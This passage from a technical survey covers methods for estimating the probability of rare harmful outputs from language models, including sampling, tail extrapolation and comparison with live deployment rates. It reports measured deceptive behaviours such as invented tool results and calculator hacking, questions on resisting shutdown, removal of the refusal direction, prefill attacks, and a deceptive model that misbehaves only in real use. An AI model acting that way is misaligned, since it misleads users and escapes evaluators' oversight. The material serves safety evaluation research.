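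| Request category | Reference from 10,000 plain samples | Weighted Ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 | 0.0179 | 0.0118 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | 0.0213 | 0.0079 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0057 | 0 |

Weighted Ensemble came closest in every row, but these events are too common to show an advantage over plain sampling. For the first two, estimates from 1,024 plain draws would have standard errors of about 0.0050 and 0.0060, slightly below the reported spreads of 0.0052 and 0.0076 for Weighted Ensemble. The other methods also did poorly at their own task. Only 2.3 percent of the disinformation replies from Angell and colleagues' method were harmful, a lower share than the original model produces.

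Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. For another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the probability of a harmful story from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. Estimates from reused Weighted Ensemble samples differed from the new reference value by 1 to 14 percent, while those from the two proposal-based methods were about 60 percent too low. The proposal-based samples were concentrated on stories that met the original threshold, so they covered the newly included ones poorly.

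### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also extends many partial completions in parallel and copies the promising ones. The twisted version uses a twist function $\psi$ to estimate each prefix's continuation value. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced learned twist functions for language models. A twist can guide only the resampling, or it can also guide the choice of tokens by weighting the probability of each next token $v$ by $\psi(yv)$, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains.

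If the program draws the next token from a distribution $q$, the partial completion receives the weight

$$\frac{p(v \mid y)}{q(v \mid y)} \cdot \frac{\psi(yv)}{\psi(y)}.$$

The program then resamples all partial completions in proportion to their weights. $\psi$ is 1 for the empty prefix, and the judge's verdict replaces it at the end. The estimate is the product of the average weights at each step.

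A rough twist is enough for a correct average. In the toy model, suppose the twist is 0.5 after "Sure" and 0.001 after "No", although the true continuation values are 0.6 and 0.0001. Multiplying by the token probabilities gives 0.0005 and 0.000999, so the program draws "Sure" a third of the time. If the original model writes the rest, a harmful completion gets a final weight of $1/0.5 = 2$ after "Sure" and $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ after "No". The estimate is then on average

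$$0.0005 \times 0.6 \times 2 + 0.000999 \times 0.0001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.0006999,$$

which is exactly right. The gain over plain sampling is 4.6, compared with at most 1.5 for Weighted Ensemble, because the twist makes the model say "Sure" more often. With perfect twists at every token, a single completion would give the exact answer.

*Foresight* (2026), a paper on rare events in other random processes, notes that any positive twist leaves the estimate unbiased. A learned classifier used as the twist therefore affects only the estimate's precision, even if it is miscalibrated. Using the classifier's output directly as the estimate would provide no error bar, and the result would be biased if the classifier were miscalibrated.

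A good twist is hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues train theirs by contrasting samples from the model with samples from the target distribution. If the target is harmful completions, this training needs genuine examples of the rare event, as Yang and colleagues point out. In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) also find that learning becomes hard when the desired outputs are unlikely. They therefore retrain the model repeatedly on its own guided outputs, which moves it closer to the target. This makes such outputs easier to generate, but estimating their probability under the original model would still require importance weights.

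Yang and colleagues tried a version without a learned twist. At each step, it sampled 20 short continuations, looked two tokens ahead and scored prefixes by how probable they made the target token. Across ten token events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of plain sampling. Repeated resampling had left copies of only a few high-scoring prefixes. The result shows how a shortsighted twist can fail, but it provides little evidence about learned twists.

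In August 2026, four of the five Weighted Ensemble researchers proposed an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Their main Weighted Ensemble comparisons use Zhao and colleagues' original method instead.

### Cutting a completion and regenerating its end

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a finished completion and change it repeatedly. Their aim is to map the whole distribution of a numerical score $\phi(y)$, including its rarest values. They do so by sampling from tilted distributions,

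$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\,P(y)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A negative $\lambda$ favors high scores and a positive one favors low scores, while completions with the same score keep their original relative probabilities.

To sample from a tilted distribution, the program cuts the current completion at a random position and has the original model write a new ending. For completions of a fixed length, it accepts the new version with probability

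$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps the old one. With $\lambda = -1$, it accepts every increase in the score but accepts a drop of 2 points only 13.5 percent of the time. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method needs only completions and scores. An outsider could use it on a commercial service that allows users to supply the start of a reply.

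Runs with different values of $\lambda$ cover different ranges of scores. If scores of 10 and 8 are equally common in the run with $\lambda = -1$, then in the original distribution 10 is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ times as common as 8. Multiplying such ratios across overlapping runs shows how common very rare scores are relative to ordinary ones. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a standard method from computational chemistry, combines all the runs and estimates the unknown $Z(\lambda)$ values at the same time.

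Dorman and colleagues applied the method to an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model with one main prompt and 100-token completions. The two scores were the completion's log-probability and a readability index, which estimates how advanced a reader must be to understand the text. They ran chains with ten increasingly strong tilts in each direction and added 200,000 plain samples. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million plain completions, which took about as many generated tokens, roughly 400 million.

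Plain sampling left many of the extreme score ranges empty. The tilted runs covered them and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could detect, with much narrower relative confidence intervals in the tails. Many of the hard-to-read stories they produced repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in "Trurururu", yet the model gave them high probabilities.

The estimates for the rarest completions are uncertain. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some of these estimates changed by nearly their full value, so they think the estimates are probably right only in order of magnitude. Plain sampling can't check them, because it produces too few such completions.

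Yang and colleagues tested the method on five of their single-token GPT-2 events, which have accurate reference probabilities. The score reflected the probability the model assigned to the target token over a ten-token completion.

| Target token | Reference probability | Share of sampled completions with the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
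| "atten" | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| "iminary" | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0 |
| "sembly" | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | 0 |

Each estimate used 128,000 completions. Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, came within a factor of 1.6 for all five events with somewhat less computation. They attribute the zeros to the changes being local, since regenerating endings may never reach an isolated group of completions. They also warn that the chains can pass standard convergence checks without finding the event.

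The third column suggests a simpler explanation, that the tilts were weak. They made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as under the original model and "atten" about six times as common. Yang and colleagues used the same ten strengths for every event and didn't tune them. The test shows that the method can miss an event completely at these settings, but stronger tilts might have found the rarer tokens.

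### Failures that give no warning

All these methods need a way to tell whether one partial or harmless completion is closer to the event than another, which a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide. If every harmless completion scores 0, Dorman and colleagues' rule accepts every change from one harmless completion to another, so the search for the first harmful one is no better directed than plain sampling. They acknowledge that a property that is almost always zero requires a smoothly varying substitute correlated with it.

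Such a substitute may be hard to find. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. It is easy to tell whether the agent has done so, but there is no natural measure of how close it came. The continuation value would be the ideal score, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. They suggest scoring a necessary condition instead, such as issuing a delete command. This also favors harmless attempts by agents without the required permissions, which wastes some samples. A score that misses a common route to the event is worse, because the samples may then contain almost none of the harm that arises that way.

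In the extreme case, every prefix has a continuation value of one in a million until the last token, which determines the outcome. No grouping can help Weighted Ensemble here, and moving places between groups increases the variance. If two groups hold 90 and 10 percent of the probability and each gets half the places, the variance is $0.9^2/0.5 + 0.1^2/0.5 = 1.64$ times that of plain sampling.

Even when a failure takes only one token, the model's next-token probabilities can show that it is becoming more likely before it is sampled. Suppose the failure is a particular command, and its probability rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-4}$ after certain prefixes. A program that reads these probabilities can favor those prefixes without having sampled the command. Yang and colleagues' token scores work this way. But the evaluator has to know which tokens to look for, and dangerous advice can begin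 with ordinary words.

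## Extrapolating from observed behaviour to rarer failures and new prompts

The sampling methods described so far estimate the probability of harm by trying to generate harmful completions. Extrapolation instead measures a behavior where it is common enough to observe and extends the trend to where it is not. An evaluator can extend a trend from a small set of prompts to a much larger one, or from an unsafe model to a safer one. Either way, the estimate depends on the assumption that the trend continues beyond what the evaluator has observed.

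### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger set

Jones and colleagues ask how dangerous the worst of, say, 100,000 prompts will be when an evaluator has tested only 1,000. A test with one reply per prompt may produce no failures. But each prompt has its own elicitation probability, and the largest of these probabilities provide information about the untested prompts.

Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold that a random prompt's elicitation probability reaches or exceeds with probability $1/n$. Among $n$ random prompts, at least one reaches $Q(n)$ with probability $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n \approx 0.63$, so $Q(n)$ is a reasonable forecast of the highest elicitation probability among them. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a direct estimate of $Q(100)$ but not of $Q(100{,}000)$.

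To extend the estimate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. They assume that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

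$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

(The paper prints $b$ with the opposite sign.) It follows that $-\ln Q(n)$ is proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks it by the same factor.

If $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$, the exponent shrinks in magnitude from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks to 2/3 of its previous value with each further tenfold increase in the argument of $Q$.

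| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

The double logarithm keeps every forecast probability below 1. A straight line fitted to the exponents themselves would give a probability of 1 for 100,000 prompts and an impossible 100 for a million.

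The forecast can be very sensitive to small changes in the data. If $Q(1{,}000)$ were $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.0003, and if it were $10^{-3}$, the forecast would be 0.18. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel family produces a straight line here. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it intuitively, by analogy with the power laws that relate a model's prediction error to the amount of training. The theory doesn't guarantee that this choice is right, or that ten points from a small test lie far enough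 into the tail. For example, if an output filter kept every prompt's elicitation probability below 0.01, the fitted line would eventually pass that ceiling and continue toward 1.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test misuse, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that complies with harmful requests write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They forecast how two Claude models and the corresponding base models would respond. To test for misaligned actions, they wrote 107 questions, each with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model.

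The forecasts extended from at most 1,000 prompts to between 10,000 and 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. Jones and colleagues compared them with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table shows the average errors of both methods, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Forecast | Event measured | Tail fit: typical error | Normal fit: typical error |
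|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst prompt | one fixed sentence | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Misuse, share of prompts above a threshold | a keyword after given words | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | one fixed sentence | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned action, worst system prompt | one answer letter | 1.14-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned action, share above 0.5 | one answer letter | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

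The tail fit was clearly better, but a typical error of 47-fold is large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst misuse prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the typical error, which was between 16-fold and 29-fold with 1,000 prompts, depending on how far the forecast extended. The tail fit was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the normal fit.

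The errors for the worst system prompt were small partly because many of the probabilities were already high and none could exceed 1. When no system prompt in the test raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, the typical error rose to a factor of about 1.5. The normal fit did about as well as the tail fit for averages and other summaries over ten questions. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended situations.

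### What the exact probabilities stand in for

Every event in the table is a fixed token sequence, so Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against exact probabilities for 100,000 prompts per question. But these probabilities differ from the probability of harm. In the chlorine gas test, for example, they exclude replies that name the same two household products in the opposite order.

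The keyword test supplies the words before the keyword, so it measures the risk from an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply, which many services don't allow. A large share of prompts can therefore exceed the test's threshold even if the model would almost never write those first words on its own.

Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checking whether the keyword appeared anywhere. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst prompt in the larger set would be no worse than the worst one tested. When the maximum rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecasts were right about this three times out of four.

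This is the most relevant evidence for real harm, but in most cases it covers only a tenfold to hundredfold extrapolation, and the probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred replies. The keyword check also makes mistakes that a good judge would not, because its keywords include "flow", "carbon" and "red", which can appear in a harmless reply or a refusal.

Angell and colleagues replaced the keywords with a judge's verdicts. Their importance sampler supplied an estimated probability of harm for each of 7,725 paraphrased requests, 25 versions of 309 originals. They put 30 percent of these in an evaluation set and used them to forecast the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the forecast probability that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

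$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If 5 of 2,300 evaluation prompts exceed the threshold, the forecast probability that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it is about 89 percent. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts closely matched the results on the remaining 70 percent of the paraphrases at different thresholds.

They discuss extreme-value theory but don't fit a tail. The formula assumes only that new prompts come independently from the same distribution as the tested ones. But it can't predict anything worse than the worst tested prompt, because above that level $F(\tau) = 1$ and the forecast is zero however many new prompts there are.

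Their test was also easier than forecasting for a real deployment. Each request had 25 paraphrases, which were split at random, so the evaluation set almost certainly included some version of every request, and the forecasts were for new wordings of requests already in that set. Because the importance sampler produced the probabilities in both sets, comparing them would not have revealed an error common to both.

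### Extrapolating from a less safe model

An evaluator can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the model. Suppose that a second version of the model complies with harmful requests much more often. Before applying softmax, each version gives every possible next token a score. A blended model draws its tokens from a weighted average of these scores:

$$s_\alpha = \alpha\, s_{\text{target}} + (1 - \alpha)\, s_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

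The blend is the model under test at $\alpha = 1$ and the unsafe version at $\alpha = 0$. The evaluator measures how often the blend complies at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extrapolates the line to $\alpha = 1$.

The toy model shows why the line can be straight. The target opens with "Sure" with probability 0.001. Suppose the unsafe version does so with probability 0.5 and otherwise behaves identically. Blending the scores blends the log-odds, so each third of the way from the unsafe version to the target divides the odds of "Sure" by ten. Its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.091, then 0.0099, then 0.001. Once the probability is small, its logarithm falls almost linearly. No theorem guarantees this near-linear fall for a whole reply, which depends on hundreds of tokens.

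Researchers tested the method on Qwen3-4B in 2026. They made the unsafe version by removing the activation direction associated with refusal, and fitted the line to compliance rates below 50 percent. From 200 harmful requests, they took those that the original model had refused in all 100 replies and tried to predict which it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling.

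The 30-fold saving applies to sorting requests into those with some compliance and those with none. The measure of success was how often a request from the first group scored higher than one from the second. Estimates that were all 100 times too low would have sorted the requests equally well, so the result doesn't imply the same saving in estimating probabilities. The researchers also caution that the method needs a model in which the behavior is more common, and that the straight line they observed may not hold elsewhere.

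The estimate can miss a form of harm that the unsafe version doesn't make more common. Suppose the target opened with "Sure" with probability one in a million instead of one in a thousand, while harm after "No" still had probability 0.0001 in every blend. With 100 replies per setting, almost all the harm the evaluator saw would follow "Sure". Extrapolating that harm perfectly to the target would give $6 \times 10^{-7}$, but the true probability of harm is about $10^{-4}$.

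### Random prompts and a deterministic model

In the studies above, chance enters mainly through the model's choice of tokens. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, put all of it in the prompt. Their models use greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one next token. They draw prompts at random and ask how often that token is a particular rare one, $t$:

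$$P_{x \sim D}\left[\text{the most probable token after } x \text{ is } t\right].$$

Each token of the prompt is drawn independently under the distribution $D$. One version produces strings of hexadecimal digits, and another produces English words in no meaningful order. Wu and Hilton tested eight such distributions on transformers with one, two and four layers. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to obtain reference values and chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

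Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the prompts instead of the replies. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling samples prompt tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes one token of a prompt at a time in a random walk that favors prompts with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

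The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates how often the gap would be zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each final activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the resulting vectors would produce the target. This turns 65,000 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

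This recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose the target appears when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme once in 10,000 prompts. Assuming independence gives a probability of $10^{-8}$. The true value would be $10^{-4}$ if the two extremes always occurred together and 0 if they never did.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Of the two, the method that treats positions separately was best on smaller models, and the random walk was best on larger ones. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), attributes this difference to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens.

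This ranking depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton used a loss of $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$ for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of 0 has an infinite loss. Several methods often returned 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have for a new rare event.

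In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is 0. The importance-sampling methods often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so they gave an estimate of 0. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They also added a splitting method that works on activation vectors. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

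If underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, the new method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. If underestimates are much worse, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The original ranking therefore reflects the quality of the adjusted estimates more than the results an evaluator would get in practice.

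The new method also has to assume a distribution for the activations. It fits a separate bell-like curve with heavy tails to each coordinate, then explores the fitted distribution, which may include vectors that no real prompt produces. On hexadecimal prompts it badly underestimated some probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu attribute this to a poor fit in the tail.

All these results are for single tokens produced by very small models after unnatural prompts. ARC notes that a filter could block a single dangerous token, while the behaviors that worry people involve long outputs or actions. It studies activation methods because searching for a harmful input can be infeasible. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a probability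 of $2^{-256}$ for that hash.

### Choosing a distribution of prompts for a black-box model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) studies random prompts on full-sized models, including commercial ones whose activations are hidden. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the token embedding space of a small surrogate model. It then adds the token nearest each point to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model under test as text.

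A small change in the random numbers makes only a small change in the prompt, so the evaluator can use splitting to move toward prompts with increasingly severe results. The researchers measured two behaviors, replies of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, and both have the kind of numerical score that splitting needs.

The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. The table gives the estimated probability of a 20,000-token reply for prompts built with the tested model's token space and for prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B's.

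| Model | Own token space | Qwen3-0.6B's token space |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Changing the surrogate changed Nemotron's result by a factor of 59. Nemotron looks far worse than Mistral in the first column but far better in the second. Only the second column uses the same prompts for all the models, so it alone supports a comparison, and only on those prompts. The paper describes its results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

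With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimate was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. Nearly all of the GPT-5.4 replies that reached the limit consisted entirely of hidden reasoning. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude, which suggests that the prompts differ greatly from ordinary requests. Both commercial models sampled their replies at random, so the estimates reflect randomness in both the prompts and the replies.

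In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the 95 percent confidence interval. The researchers limit their accuracy claims to the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

### Forecasts compared with live traffic

For a deployed system, the natural distribution of prompts is what its users send. In OpenAI's replay method, described in the first section, the new model answers messages from recent conversations with the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the resulting forecasts with rates in real ChatGPT traffic after release. For GPT-5.4 they used about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. The table gives rates for eight of their 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 turns.

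| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts that its reasoning indicates are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
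| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Deceptive behavior was much more common than most of the disallowed content. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about once in 480 turns, while it helped with violent wrongdoing about once in 6,300. These rates cover reasoning models and users who let OpenAI use their data for improvement. They exclude business accounts, conversations with attachments and programs that access the model directly, so multiplying them by all of ChatGPT's traffic wouldn't give a valid total.

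Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate, but the worst underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test system and the real one. When they used the same test system for both sets of conversations, the largest discrepancy was about 2.5-fold, so differences in user messages mattered less than differences between the systems.

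Forecasts were most useful when a rate changed substantially. For changes of at least 1.5-fold across three releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where OpenAI also had a test built from prompts that had caused problems before, replay was right 92 percent of the time and the older test 54 percent. But replay did not beat assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse. An earlier forecast predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

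Not all of these forecasts were made before release. Williams and colleagues improved the test system and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before looking at the live results. The same language model graded both sides of each comparison, so the agreement doesn't show how often it produced false positives. For extremism, a false-positive rate of 5 in 100,000 could account for the entire live figure.

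Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. This result is encouraging for behaviors that occur several times in 100,000 turns, but it provides no information about much rarer ones.

### A failure mode missing from the test data

Suppose that prompts follow the table in the first part of this section, except that one in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 prompts would include no such prompt 98 percent of the time. The ten highest scores would then fit a straight line as well as before, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would still be 0.017. But a set of 100,000 prompts would have an 86 percent chance of including the phrase, in which case the worst elicitation probability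 would be 1.

The tail fit assumes that the worst unseen prompts continue the pattern of the worst tested ones. An evaluator can't tell from the test whether a different mechanism takes over, such as a phrase that triggers harmful completions. Angell and colleagues' formula would assign that phrase zero probability. Interpolating between models doesn't help either, because the evaluator would have to apply it to a prompt that contains the phrase. Replaying real conversations would reveal the failure only if users had already typed the phrase often enough.

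Without an assumption about the tail, the evaluator has only the zero-hit bound from repeated sampling. If none of 1,000 random prompts triggers the failure mode, then at 95 percent confidence up to about 3 in 1,000 prompts could still trigger it, or about 300 in a set of 100,000.

Williams and colleagues make a similar calculation for new kinds of misbehavior in live traffic. A kind that occurs in one of every 35,000 conversations (2.86 per 100,000) would appear about 20 times in 700,000, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5 percent. They assume that their automated audit detects anything that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds. The audit found none for GPT-5.4, so under these assumptions any new kind was probably rarer than one in 35,000. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is one example, calculator hacking, which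 it would have found in simulated conversations before the release of GPT-5.1.

Testing can also miss a failure mode for reasons other than chance. ARC describes a deceptive model that looks for clues about whether it is being tested and misbehaves only in real use. More test prompts of the same kind would not expose it. ARC suggests using a distribution of prompts broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small, together with a method that can estimate the tiny probability of a catastrophe. Importance sampling would have to find an input that triggers the failure. Quadratic Logit Decomposition would not need one, but it would have to infer the failure from activations recorded while the model was behaving well.
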